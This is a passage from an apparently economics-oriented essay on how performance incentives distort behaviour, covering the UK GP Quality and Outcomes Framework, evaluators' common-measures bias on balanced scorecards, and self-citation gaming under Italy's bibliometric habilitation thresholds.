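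A third respondent pointed out that NHS spending was growing quickly at the time. As with the hospital targets, the extra money probably reduced the effect on other work, so the same scheme might displace more of it when budgets are tight.

### Spillovers to the same patients

Sutton and colleagues (2010) found the opposite effect. They examined records of 391,323 patients aged 45 and over at 315 Scottish practices from 2000–01 to 2005–06 to see whether doctors had recorded five risk factors: blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol, body mass index and alcohol consumption. The scheme paid for some of these records only in patients with certain diagnoses. For example, a practice could earn points for recording the body mass index of a patient with diabetes, but not of a patient whose only diagnosis was heart disease. The scheme did not pay for recording alcohol consumption in any patient.

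For patients with one of five chronic conditions in the scheme, recording of the factors it paid for rose by 19.9 points more than recording of unpaid factors did in patients with none of those conditions. Recording that clinical guidance recommended but the scheme did not pay for also rose, by 10.9 points, for the patients with those conditions. The economists called this a positive spillover, and it suggests that the two tasks were complements. A nurse who has already called a patient in to measure blood pressure needs only another minute to ask about alcohol.

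Recording rose most where the payment was larger and the upper threshold higher, and less where practices had longer to collect the record. The scheme was an expensive way to obtain records. If practices had started with no records, the maximum payments would have been £4.37 per record. But they had already been recording much of this information, so each additional paid record cost nearly £50, or about £25 if additional unpaid records are counted too.

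The blog Healthcare Economist suggested another possible explanation for the spillover, that doctors recorded unpaid information because they expected the NHS to reward it later. They would have been right about body mass index, since the 2006 revision added an obesity register. The blog also noted that care which leaves no record could have declined without appearing in the results. The practices had volunteered for a programme that already encouraged them to record these risk factors. Comparing patients who had a targeted condition with those who did not could also overstate the spillover, because recording for the second group would have slowed if doctors shifted attention away from them.

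A smaller English study, *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments* (Steel, Maisey and colleagues, 2007), found a similar difference between patients whose conditions were in the scheme and those whose conditions were not. It followed recorded care for four common conditions from 2003 to 2005. Performance rose from 75 to 91 per cent on six paid indicators and from 53 to 64 per cent on 15 unpaid indicators for the same conditions. For osteoarthritis and depression, which were outside the scheme, performance barely changed, from 35 to 36 per cent. The study had no earlier trend for comparison, so it cannot show how much of any change the payments caused.

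These studies suggest that the scheme's effect on unpaid care depended on the patient's diagnosis as well as the task. Patients whom practices were already calling in tended to receive more care of every kind, while others had less to gain. Doran and colleagues also thought that practices might have focused on patients who earned them rewards. But patients with hypertension were in the scheme and still had fewer unpaid tests than projected. Timing may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, because Sutton and colleagues' data end in the scheme's second year and Doran and colleagues found the shortfall in the third.

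### Continuity and blood pressure

Unlike the unpaid care discussed so far, much of what patients value in a GP, such as listening or knowing the family, isn't recorded in their notes. Surveys are one of the few ways to study it. A review of payment in primary care, *The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives*, summarises a survey by Campbell and colleagues (2010) that compared patients' reports from 2003 and 2007. Communication, nursing care, coordination and overall satisfaction had not changed significantly, but patients were less likely to say they could get an appointment with their usual doctor, and they rated continuity of care lower.

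The scheme may have reduced continuity of care. The GP who defended it reported that practices listed patients with missing entries and often delegated the work to nurses, which was efficient but meant that patients saw a different person. The review also describes research in which doctors and nurses described consultations as having two agendas, the scheme's and the patient's. Like the other national comparisons, the survey had no control group.

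The harm to unpaid care has to be weighed against what the payments achieved. Blood pressure was among the most heavily rewarded areas, and 76 of the 1,050 points were for measuring and controlling it in patients with hypertension. Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension*, followed 470,725 such patients using monthly data from before and after April 2004, which give a much firmer baseline than three annual figures. They found no change attributable to the scheme in how often doctors measured blood pressure, how many patients had it under control or how intensively doctors treated them. Rates of stroke, heart attack, kidney failure, heart failure and death did not change either. Care for hypertension had been stable or improving before the scheme began.

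*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies. Recorded quality on the median indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend one year after payment began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. Gains were largest where performance had been low, which helps to explain why blood pressure changed so little. Care that the scheme never paid for matched its earlier trend after one year and was 1.9 points below it after three. This finding adds little to the evidence on unpaid care because it comes from a single study, whose nine measurement and ten treatment indicators match those of Doran and colleagues.

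### Excluding patients from the count

Excluding patients was the easiest way to game the scheme. Suppose a practice has given the required treatment to 80 of its 100 patients with a condition. If it excludes 12 of the other 20, its score rises from 80 to 91 per cent, above a 90 per cent threshold, without any change in patients' care.

English practices excluded an average of 8.3 per cent of patients from the clinical indicators in 2006–07. In the previous year the rate was about 3 per cent for measurement activities and 13 per cent for treatments. That difference has an innocent explanation, because many more people have a medical reason to avoid a drug than to avoid a blood pressure check, but treatment targets are also harder to meet, so practices had more to gain by excluding patients from them. The two motives can't be separated using the national figures, though the figures do limit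 how much gaming of this kind there could have been. Some exclusions were clearly not gaming. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), a later study of practices' records, found many excluded patients who had received the care, and excluding such a patient lowers a practice's score.

The clearest sign that payment affected exclusions comes from QOF+, a local scheme that paid practices for meeting more ambitious targets than the national ones. In *Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management*, Pape, Huckvale and colleagues (2015) found that scores rose significantly for patients with hypertension, heart disease and stroke, but because practices excluded patients at higher rates. Some of the extra exclusions may have been sound medical judgement, since intensive treatment does not suit everyone, but the higher scores were still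 poor evidence of better care.

Excluding a patient from an indicator can also divert effort, because the practice then earns nothing by trying again to persuade or treat that person. Doran and colleagues kept excluded patients in their calculations, so exclusions did not inflate their estimates for paid care.

### When the payments stopped

The NHS withdrew some indicators over the years, which gave researchers another way to see how the payments had affected care. Kontopantelis and colleagues used records from 644 practices to study eight of these indicators. The NHS withdrew two in 2006, one for flu vaccination of people with asthma and one for blood tests for people taking lithium. It withdrew the other six in 2011, all of which rewarded practices for monitoring blood pressure, cholesterol or blood glucose.

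Performance stayed almost level after payment stopped. Of the six indicators withdrawn in 2011, only cholesterol monitoring in heart disease fell measurably below expectation, by 1.2 percentage points. The work may have become routine, but the scheme also still paid for blood pressure readings in effect, because practices earned points for controlling blood pressure and a patient without a reading counted as a failure. Kontopantelis and colleagues warned that full withdrawal might have larger effects.

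In 2014 the NHS in England stopped paying GPs for a group of indicators. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined 12 of them at 2,819 practices, along with six that were still paid. Recorded quality fell at once on all 12 and hardly changed on the other six. The biggest drop, 62.3 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with hypertension, but doctors may have kept giving the advice without recording it. Laboratory results enter the notes automatically, so a drop in recorded tests is better evidence that care changed. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, so at least part of the decline was in the care itself.

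Scotland abolished the whole scheme in April 2016 to reduce paperwork and give GPs more time with patients. It continued to collect some of the data, and England kept the scheme, so researchers could use England as a control group. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators. Relative to England, Scotland's performance had fallen significantly on 12 of them after one year and on ten after three. The largest gaps after three years were 40.2 percentage points in written care plans for people with serious mental illness and 22.8 points in foot checks for people with diabetes. Blood pressure control fell by 12.7 to 18.5 points, depending on the condition, while flu vaccination showed no significant difference.

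The blood pressure figures counted a patient as controlled only if the notes contained a recent reading, so a practice that measured less often would have appeared to control blood pressure less well, even if its patients' health had not changed. Morales told The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that it was hard to tell whether doctors had not given care or had given it without recording it. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, urged "considerable caution" for the same reason, according to the trade magazine Pulse.

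The scheme had previously paid for all 16 indicators, so the Scottish comparison shows what happened to formerly paid care, but not whether doctors spent the time they saved on care the scheme had left out. The multitask model predicts they would if the two kinds of work were substitutes.

The withdrawal studies also bear on the dispute over Doran and colleagues' projections. In Ho and colleagues' review, payment had added 0.7 points to the median indicator after three years, while indicators that lost their payment were 12.8 points below trend three years later. The two figures come from mostly different indicators, but for 14 with data on both, the gain was 1.4 points and the loss 3.9. The loss may have exceeded the gain because payment weakened doctors' professional motivation, an explanation Morales and colleagues draw from economic theory and interviews with providers. Practices may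 also have stopped recording the care they gave, or the projections from pre-2004 trends may have been too steep. If the projections were too steep, the payments achieved more than they seemed to, and the shortfall in unpaid care, which was estimated with the same kind of projection, was smaller than Doran and colleagues thought.

### A smaller scheme in England

NHS England has since reduced the scheme, retiring 32 indicators worth 212 points, or about £298 million, in 2025–26. According to Pulse's *Large chunk of QOF retired to fund global sum*, practices had for the previous couple of years received points for these indicators based on their past results, so the payments no longer depended on current work. The article lists keeping registers of patients with cancer, dementia or hypertension among the retired indicators. As with the monitoring indicators withdrawn in 2011, some of this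 work still earns money indirectly, because a practice needs to know who has hypertension to be paid for treating it.

About a third of the money went into practices' core funding and other payments, including a higher fee for childhood vaccinations. The remaining 141 points moved to nine indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke. The BMA's *GP contract changes England 2025/26* notes that the upper thresholds for these nine also rose. This gave practices that had already reached the old maximum a reason to treat more patients, but also more reason to exclude those who missed the target, as under QOF+.

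The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* reports that NHS England imposed further changes for 2026–27 after the GPs' negotiating committee rejected its offer. One new diabetes indicator requires practices to deliver all eight nationally recommended checks, and two more new indicators reward help for patients with obesity. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 582 points, 437 clinical and 145 for public health, compared with 1,050 in 2004. The cash value of a point has not risen since at least 2018, so the scheme supplies a shrinking share of practices' income. It now has less influence on GPs' attention overall, but more of that influence favours heart disease and stroke.

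## Do evaluators use every measure on a balanced scorecard?

The UK's GP scheme published how many points each indicator was worth, so doctors knew what would count. With a company scorecard, a senior manager often reads a list of measures and forms an overall judgement of the person in charge. Experiments and a study of one bank's bonus scheme show that this judgement often rests on only part of the list.

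### Kaplan and Norton's four groups

Robert Kaplan and David Norton developed the balanced scorecard during a year of research inside 12 companies, according to *20 years of studies on the balanced scorecard*. Their 1992 version kept financial figures and added three groups of operating measures, for customers, internal business processes, and innovation and learning. Later writers usually call the last group learning and growth. The financial figures show the results of past decisions, and the other three groups are meant to show what will drive future results.

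By one estimate, about half of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, use a balanced scorecard. Kumar, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Balanced scorecard*, reviewed 1,294 studies related to it.

Senior managers set the company's strategy, and each division chooses measures that fit its own part in it. A sales division might track customer satisfaction while a factory tracks quality. A *common measure* appears on the scorecard of every division that a senior manager evaluates, and a *unique measure* appears on only one. Financial measures such as return on sales are often common. Unique measures provide most of the link between a scorecard and its division's strategy, and creating that link was a large part of Kaplan and Norton's purpose.

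Meyer (2003), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, criticised the scorecard for giving no guidance on how to combine dissimilar measures into one appraisal. Meyer thought the logic of comparing the scorecard to a pilot's instruments was "impeccable", but to decide on a bonus or a promotion, someone in the company must combine many measures into a single judgement.

### Lipe and Salterio's experiment

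Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested how people judge managers' performance by asking 58 MBA students to play a senior manager at a clothing company and rate the managers of two divisions. RadWear sold clothes to urban teenagers and planned to grow by opening shops and stocking more brands. WorkWear sold business uniforms through visits to clients and was adding a catalogue and a few uniforms for men. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, reused the case and printed it in full.

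Each division's scorecard had 16 measures, four in each group. Two of the four were common and two were unique.

| Group | Common to both divisions | Unique to RadWear | Unique to WorkWear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Return on sales; sales growth | Sales from new stores; sales per square foot | Sales per visit; catalogue sales |
| Customers | Satisfaction rating; repeat sales | Mystery shopper rating; returns by customers | Growth in customers who buy only from WorkWear; referrals |
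| Internal processes | Returns to suppliers; average markdowns | Major brands per store; sales from new lines | Orders filled within a week; errors in catalogue orders |
| Learning and growth | Suggestions per employee; hours of training | Length of service of sales staff; share of stores with computers | Share of sales managers with MBAs; staff certified to use the database |

The students also saw a target for every measure and a short description of each division's strategy. Lipe and Salterio varied which division did better on the common measures and, separately, which did better on the unique ones. Each student then gave both managers a score out of 100.

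The students gave a manager a higher score when the division did well on the common measures, but not when it did well on the unique measures. The unique measures made up half of each scorecard, and the division had chosen them to fit its strategy.

Lipe and Salterio concluded that managers are more likely to disregard unique measures when making decisions if evaluators disregard them when judging results. They also concluded that evaluators may be judging divisions mainly on past performance, because common measures tend to record past results while unique ones tend to give early signs of future results.

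### Why comparison favours common measures

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy had found a similar pattern in 1974, as Weiler (2020) recounts in *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, a doctoral dissertation. They asked people to estimate the college grades of pairs of students. Both students in a pair had a score for English skills, but each student's other score was for something different, such as quantitative aptitude for the first and need for success for the second. Participants gave more weight to the common measure, even when they received feedback on the right answers, were paid, or were told not to favour it.

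Most researchers think evaluators rely on the measures that divisions have in common because these take less mental effort to compare. Suppose two divisions both aim for a 24 per cent return on sales, and one achieves 25.9 per cent and the other 24.5. An evaluator can see at once which did better. If one division slightly beats its target for sales from new stores and the other slightly beats its target for catalogue sales, the evaluator has to work out how hard each target was to reach and how much each matters. The two clothing scorecards contain 24 different measures, and an evaluator who looks only at the common ones has to consider only eight.

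Researchers call this *common-measures bias*, but some preference for common measures is reasonable. Common measures help an evaluator separate a manager's work from luck, because a bad year for clothing sales will hurt both divisions. An evaluator may also suspect that a division chose unique measures on which it expects to do well. These are reasons to give unique measures less weight, but under Holmstrom's informativeness principle they do not justify ignoring a measure that adds information.

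### Small gaps and missed targets

Gagne and colleagues suspected that the students had ignored the unique measures because the differences between the divisions were too small to notice. In Lipe and Salterio's materials, both divisions beat every target, the stronger results by an average of 10.6 per cent and the weaker ones by 6.5 per cent.

Gagne and colleagues kept the same measures but set results 20 per cent above or below target. Their participants were 24 MBA students and 16 final-year accounting students, two of whom gave unusable answers. The table shows the average score for the managers.

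| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

Good results on the unique measures raised the average score by 13.5 points, an effect that easily met the usual standard of statistical significance. Good results on the common measures raised it by 8.7 points, which narrowly missed that standard. Gagne and colleagues concluded that their study refuted Lipe and Salterio's claim.

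That conclusion is too strong, because the new experiment also changed the task. Each student saw two divisions with the same pattern of results, so if RadWear was above target on its common measures and below on its unique ones, WorkWear was too. The students therefore never had to decide which manager had done better, which is the decision common measures help with most. Gagne and colleagues also could not tell whether their result came from the larger gaps or from the missed targets.

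The scores suggest that the missed targets explain the result. A manager with no misses got 91, and a manager who missed either set of targets or both got between 69 and 75. With only 38 usable participants, this pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, evaluators notice a unique measure when it goes badly wrong and overlook it when one division does a little better than another. Most differences between competent managers are small ones like this.

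### Attempts to remove the bias

Evaluators may neglect unique measures to save effort or because they distrust the figures. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested a remedy for each. They required some managers to justify their ratings to a superior, which should make them work harder, and gave some an independent report vouching for the quality of the measures, which should reduce distrust. Either step increased the use of unique measures, so a company may be able to choose whichever is cheaper.

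Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), also in a paper called *The Balanced Scorecard*, tried to show evaluators why the unique measures mattered. They compared measures linked to a division's strategy with measures that were not. Evaluators gave more weight to the linked measures only if they had detailed information about the strategy. Those who had it relied more on linked measures than on common ones, while the others did the reverse. Overall, evaluators still relied more on common measures than on unique ones.

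Humphreys and Trotman (2011), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, found that the bias disappeared when evaluators had information about the strategy and every measure on the scorecard was linked to it. The bias remained when only some measures were linked or when evaluators did not know the strategy. Few real scorecards are likely to have every measure linked to strategy, because companies also include measures out of habit or at head office's request.

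Advice from a boss can help too. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, gave some participants their supervisor's suggestions on how to use a scorecard before they rated two managers. Those participants used more unique measures than those without the suggestions. Kang and Fredin warn that evaluators may give up if the advice is too complicated, and that junior managers may feel pressured by clear guidance from the top. Some participants may therefore have been following orders without having changed their minds about the measures.

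Weiler describes further attempts to reduce the bias. Kip Krumwiede and colleagues (2013) told evaluators after each round which measures had predicted later performance, and this reduced the bias. Evaluators with long experience of judging staff were also less prone to it, so experiments with students may overstate the problem in companies. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2004) asked participants to score each of the 16 measures separately, combined the scores mechanically, and then let participants adjust the total. This also reduced the bias, but someone has to choose the weights beforehand, which is difficult.

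William Dilla and Paul Steinbart (2005) found that students who had been taught about scorecards in two class sessions used both kinds of measure, but not equally. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so something other than the training could explain the result.

### A replication in 2020

Weiler ran a controlled test of training on 108 undergraduates, using a modernised version of the clothing case. WorkWear always outperformed RadWear on only one kind of measure, either common or unique, where it beat its targets by 8 per cent and RadWear beat its own by 2 per cent. When WorkWear led on the common measures, students rated its manager about five points higher than RadWear's. When it led on the unique measures, the two managers' ratings were almost equal. The bias therefore reappeared 20 years after the original study, although the five-point difference was only weakly significant.

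Half of the students then watched a three-minute video about the balanced scorecard, and the others watched one about how to use the semicolon. All of them then rated the same two managers again. They also reported how important each measure had been to their ratings.

After watching the scorecard video, the students reported giving more importance to several non-financial measures, such as those on customers and on learning and growth. But the video had no overall effect on their ratings of the managers, and only changes in the importance they gave to WorkWear's financial measures were associated with changes in their ratings. A company that surveyed its evaluators after such a course could wrongly conclude that it had worked.

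Weiler repeated the test with 80 people recruited online, 73 of whom had not studied business. They rated WorkWear's manager between five and six and a half points higher than RadWear's, whichever kind of measure produced WorkWear's lead. Because they showed no bias, this version could not test whether a longer training exercise would remove it.

Weiler suggests that business students favour measures they know from their courses, especially common financial and customer measures. The undergraduates considered the common measures more important in those two categories, but the unique ones more important in the other two. If Weiler is right, the bias comes from professional habit as well as the difficulty of comparison. However, the online sample was small, and its participants may have differed from the undergraduates in other ways.

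### A bank that abandoned its scorecard

In these experiments, nobody's pay depended on the ratings. In a 2003 article, Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer, the scorecard critic quoted above, followed a bonus scheme over several years at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank. The bank had a balanced scorecard, but supervisors decided how much each measure counted towards a bonus.

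According to Martin's summary of the results, supervisors gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones. Economic theory suggests giving more weight to non-financial measures that better predict later financial results, but the supervisors did not do this. They favoured measures with targets over those without. They also preferred objective figures to subjective ones for financial and customer measures, but not for measures of strategy.

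Supervisors also considered factors that were not on the scorecard, ignored measures that were on it, and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Staff complained of favouritism in the bonuses, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. It went back to a bonus formula based on revenue alone, the kind of narrow financial measure that a scorecard is meant to replace.

The bank's staff could not be sure which measures would count. Smith had suggested such uncertainty as a remedy for holding back, but many of the staff saw it as unfair. Some of the supervisors' discretion may have been sensible, since a supervisor can discount a figure that someone has manipulated. But the criteria kept changing, so staff could not tell good judgement from favouritism.

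### Written weights and actual weights

Evaluators may therefore ignore some of the measures listed on a scorecard. An agent who learns which measures affect the evaluation has a reason to concentrate on those, so work covered only by an ignored measure is in much the same position as unmeasured work. Similarly, in AI training, the criteria in a rubric may not influence the final score as their written weights imply.

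In the three-task teacher example, suppose the school announces a bonus rate of 0.5 for basic skills and 0.5 for writing, but the head who awards the money looks only at basic skills. Once the teacher realises this, she behaves as if only basic skills earned a bonus. The head's neglect of writing hurts the school if curiosity is worth no more than the other tasks, but helps it if curiosity is worth 4. Ignoring a measure can therefore accidentally help the school when the scheme should never have rewarded that measure.

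The scorecard experiments measured how evaluators rated managers, so the effect on managers' effort remains a prediction. Weiler notes that researchers still need to test how the bias changes what managers do in later periods.

Chief executives' pay shows a similar imbalance. Marc Epstein and Marie-Josée Roy (2005) analysed how companies on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies set it. Weiler reports that all of them used financial criteria, 42 per cent used customer criteria, 13.5 per cent used business-process criteria and 10 per cent used employee-growth criteria. Some of these companies may not have had scorecards, so the figures don't show how many had adopted non-financial measures and then ignored them.

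A company can make every measure count by fixing the weights in a formula. Albertsen and Lueg (2014), who reviewed research on scorecards and pay, found that organisations generally used similar formulas. They also found that the supposed links between measures, such as training leading to satisfied customers and then to profit, did not always hold. If a formula relies on a false link, it will consistently reward the wrong work.

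Evaluators may also be less likely to consider events outside an employee's control when the company supplies the weights, according to research by James Long, Lasse Mertins and Brian Vansant (2015) described in the Journal of Accountancy. A shop manager whose street was closed for repairs might then get a low score that an evaluator with more freedom would have corrected. The bank's supervisors had that freedom, but they also used it to ignore useful measures.

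Evidence on whether scorecards improve results is limited. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms using the scorecard process were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but that the process had almost no association with economic performance. The weak association could arise because evaluators ignore much of the scorecard, because the measures are badly chosen, or because struggling firms tend to adopt scorecards. A comparison between firms cannot separate these explanations.

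## Do several bibliometric thresholds stop researchers gaming them?

The supervisors at Global Financial Services could ignore any measure on the bank's scorecard. Italian professors who judged candidates for promotion had less freedom after 2010, because the law required candidates to reach published thresholds on several measures of research output. Parliament wanted to curb cronyism and favouritism towards internal candidates. A friendly committee could no longer simply ignore a missed threshold, but candidates could still look for ways to raise their scores.

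### The national habilitation

Italy's Law 240 of 2010 created a national qualification, the Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale or habilitation, which researchers needed before they could apply to become associate or full professors. A new government agency, ANVUR, calculated the thresholds. In the hard sciences, the life sciences and engineering, it used the number of journal articles, the number of citations to those and other papers, and the h-index. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. In most of the humanities and social sciences, it counted publications, books, and articles in leading journals, but not citations.

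Candidates had to pass two of the three thresholds. At first, ANVUR set each threshold at the median for professors who already held the rank, so an aspiring full professor had to outscore half of the existing ones on two measures. A committee of five professors then made the final decision on those who passed.

Passing the thresholds did not end the incentive to raise one's numbers, whereas meeting a fixed target tends to end it for hospitals. University panels also had to consider publication and citation figures when they later ranked the qualified candidates. Even full professors had to pass thresholds to sit on the committees. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, point out that the citation measures included self-citations. Researchers could therefore raise their scores by citing their own earlier work.

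### Three measures and one tactic

Suppose an author has ten papers, cited 30, 22, 18, 15, 13, 11, 10, 9, 9 and 9 times. All ten have at least nine citations, but only seven have at least ten, so the h-index is 9. The author then publishes another paper that cites the three papers with nine citations. All ten older papers now have at least ten, so the h-index rises to 10. The table compares the author's record with a set of invented thresholds.

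| Measure | Before | After | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Citations | 146 | 149 | 160 |
| h-index | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Thresholds passed | 0 | 2 | 2 needed |

One article with three extra references takes the author from failing every threshold to qualifying. The article may be sound, and the author may have planned to write it anyway.

The tactic works on paper counts, citation counts and the h-index because all three are calculated from the same list of papers. The h-index can never exceed the number of papers, and its square can never exceed the number of citations. Meyer and Gupta advised organisations to choose indicators that do not rise and fall together, but these three largely do. AI benchmarks that share a weakness have the same problem.

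Self-citation has limits. To reach an h-index of 11, this author would need one more citation for each of four older papers and eleven for the new one. If nobody else cites the new paper, that means writing at least eleven more. Raising an h-index through self-citation is easiest when several papers are just below the next level, and researchers who know the threshold can check whether their own papers are.

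If a colleague adds the same three references to their own paper instead, the author's h-index and citation count rise just as much. The author can return the favour, and neither will have a suspicious number of self-citations. Researchers call this arrangement a citation club.

### Who cited themselves more

If the thresholds caused researchers to cite themselves more, self-citation should have risen most among those with the most to gain and not at all in fields where citations did not count. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues tested this in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, which covers 886 Italian scientists in four fields between 2002 and 2014. Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering used the citation measures, but applied economics did not.

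Self-citations grew significantly in the three fields that counted citations, but not in applied economics. The rise was steepest in managerial engineering, where self-citations per article almost tripled among assistant professors between 2011 and 2014. They rose by 91 per cent among associate professors and 43 per cent among full professors. In psychiatry they rose by 73 per cent among assistant professors and 61 per cent among associate professors, and in genetics they rose by 33 per cent among assistant professors. In all three fields, less-cited scientists increased their self-citations more than well-cited ones did.

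The percentage increases are large partly because researchers had rarely cited themselves before. Self-citations tripled in managerial engineering, but that added less than one per article. Still, as the worked example shows, a few well-placed citations can be enough to meet a threshold. Applied economics is also the only comparison field, and economists may differ from geneticists in other ways that affect how they cite.

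Larger studies found a smaller and more even change. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 Italian professors. Self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 per cent after the habilitation began, once they adjusted for other influences such as how many of their own papers each professor could cite and how specialised the professor was. The increase appeared in every discipline and rank, varied with how much a professor stood to gain from qualifying, and involved very few extreme cases.

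*The practice of self-citations* (2019) examined 35,673 articles by applicants in the first round of the habilitation. Self-citation rose in several of the 24 disciplines, and the evidence linking the rise to the new rules was stronger in ten of them.

Abramo and colleagues warn that a rise in self-citation is not necessarily gaming. Scientists who used to omit their own relevant earlier work may cite it more carefully once citations matter. Their bibliographies become more accurate, but the measure still changes its meaning, because the same research now produces more citations than before.

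### Italy's inwardness

Counts of individual self-citations miss citation clubs, so Baccini and colleagues looked at whole countries. They defined a country's *inwardness* as

I = 100 × S / C

C is the number of citations that the country's papers receive, and S is the number of those citations that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. If two Italian professors cite each other, S goes up even though neither has cited their own work.

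Baccini and colleagues calculated inwardness for the G10, a group of eleven rich countries despite its name, using papers from 2000 to 2016 in the Scopus database. The table shows the change in inwardness, in percentage points, for some of these countries.

| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | +1.82 | +8.29 |
| Germany | +1.69 | +5.47 |
| United Kingdom | +1.45 | +4.40 |
| France | +1.57 | +2.68 |
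| United States | +0.14 | +2.87 |
| Average of all eleven | +1.24 | +3.98 |

Italy's inwardness kept pace with that of the other countries until about 2009. It rose from 22.4 per cent in 2008 to 30.7 per cent in 2016, second only to the United States. The table's average includes Italy, and the other ten countries alone rose by about 3.6 points. If Italy had risen by the same amount, its inwardness would have reached about 26 per cent. The rise in the other countries therefore doesn't explain roughly five of every hundred citations that Italian papers received.

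Inwardness can rise without strategic citing. When Italian and French authors write a paper together, any later citation from either country counts as domestic for both, so more international collaboration raises inwardness. But collaboration in Italy did not rise unusually, and it remained low compared with other European countries. Researchers might also have moved to narrower topics with fewer people to cite. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this, but found it implausible that researchers across most fields would do so suddenly, only in Italy and just as the rules changed. Italy had the largest increase in inwardness in 23 of 27 fields. They concluded that the most likely explanation was widespread strategic citing, through both self-citations and citation clubs.

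Singh Chawla (2019), in *Researchers in Italy are increasingly citing researchers in Italy*, reported that Ludo Waltman, an information scientist at Leiden University, had found essentially the same results using the Web of Science instead of Scopus. The pattern is therefore not specific to Scopus, though Waltman's check does not show what caused it.

### The dispute over the cause

ANVUR's president and director objected that inwardness had begun to rise before 2010, so nobody could be sure that the regulations were responsible. Baccini and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Their graph plots each citation under the year the cited paper was published, and researchers cite work that is already a few years old. If Italians began citing each other more in 2011, their 2009 papers would also collect more domestic citations. This explains the early rise, but it also means that the graph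 doesn't show exactly when researchers changed their behaviour.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who compiles rankings of highly cited scientists, told *Nature* that the effect was not extreme and could be due to chance or, if real, to a minority of researchers. Chance is hard to rule out when only one country stands out, but the studies of individual professors make that explanation less likely.

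In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) used Ioannidis's database of roughly 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists, 2,303 of them Italian. The typical Italian scientist's ratio of self-citations to citations from others was close to the German, Japanese and French ratios. The ranking based on 2017 alone included 11.5 per cent more Italians than the ranking based on whole careers, while the number from each of the other five countries they studied fell. They took this as evidence that ANVUR's evaluations had improved Italian research.

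In the same data, 48 of the listed Italians, or 2.08 per cent, had at least as many self-citations in 2017 as citations from others. In the other five countries the share was between 0.21 and 0.56 per cent. D'Antuono and Ciavarella considered the Italian figure too small to matter.

It may also overstate what those 48 people did themselves. Ioannidis's database counts a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. Abramo and colleagues checked an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate appeared to be 92 per cent, and found that the true figure was below 25 per cent. The other supposed self-citations came from a prolific co-author who had cited their joint papers.

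The larger problem with the rebuttal is that it sampled scientists among the most cited in the world, who were probably already far above the thresholds and had little to gain from a few extra citations. Seeber and colleagues found the greatest growth in self-citation among junior and less-cited researchers, most of whom would not appear in such a ranking. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves suggested in *The real reasons behind Italy's rise in scientific citations* (2019) that young researchers hoping to pass the habilitation might have caused some of the rise, and they advised evaluators to exclude self-citations. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether self-citation rose than about how much it distorted Italian science.

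None of these studies can establish researchers' motives. The individual data show more self-citation, concentrated where it benefited researchers, but they can't distinguish padding from more careful referencing. Inwardness counts citation clubs together with ordinary references to Italian work, so nobody knows how common the clubs were.

ANVUR introduced another incentive besides the thresholds in 2011, when it began a national assessment of universities that relied heavily on citation data for articles. According to Research Professional News' *Study suggests advent of assessment drove “anomalous” national citation patterns*, the assessment's 2023 results determined up to 30 per cent of universities' basic budgets. A university could therefore have encouraged its staff to cite one another even if none of them needed a promotion. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations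 1996-2019* (2023) extended the data by several years and again found Italy to be the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, but it could not separate the effects of the two incentives either.

### Would better indicators solve the problem?

The obvious fix is to exclude self-citations, which D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommended, as did Seeber and colleagues. In the worked example, this would cancel the gains in citations and h-index, leaving only the extra article. Researchers would still benefit indirectly from citing themselves, because self-citations advertise a paper to other readers. Abramo and colleagues cite a Norwegian study by Fowler and Aksnes (2007), which estimated that each self-citation brings about one extra citation from others after a year and about three after five years.

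Excluding self-citations also does nothing about citation clubs, whose members cite one another. In *The Italian miracle is an illusion* (Times Higher Education), Baccini and his co-authors rejected the idea that excluding self-citations would cure the distortion. As a partial remedy, Seeber and colleagues proposed giving less weight to each further citation from the same person. Club members would then need more partners to gain as much.

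Researchers can also buy citations. In an undercover test reported in 2024, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi created a profile for an invented scientist and bought it 50 citations for $300. The author in the worked example needed three citations. Rules about self-citations or repeated citations might not catch such a purchase, because the seller can spread the references over several papers by different authors.

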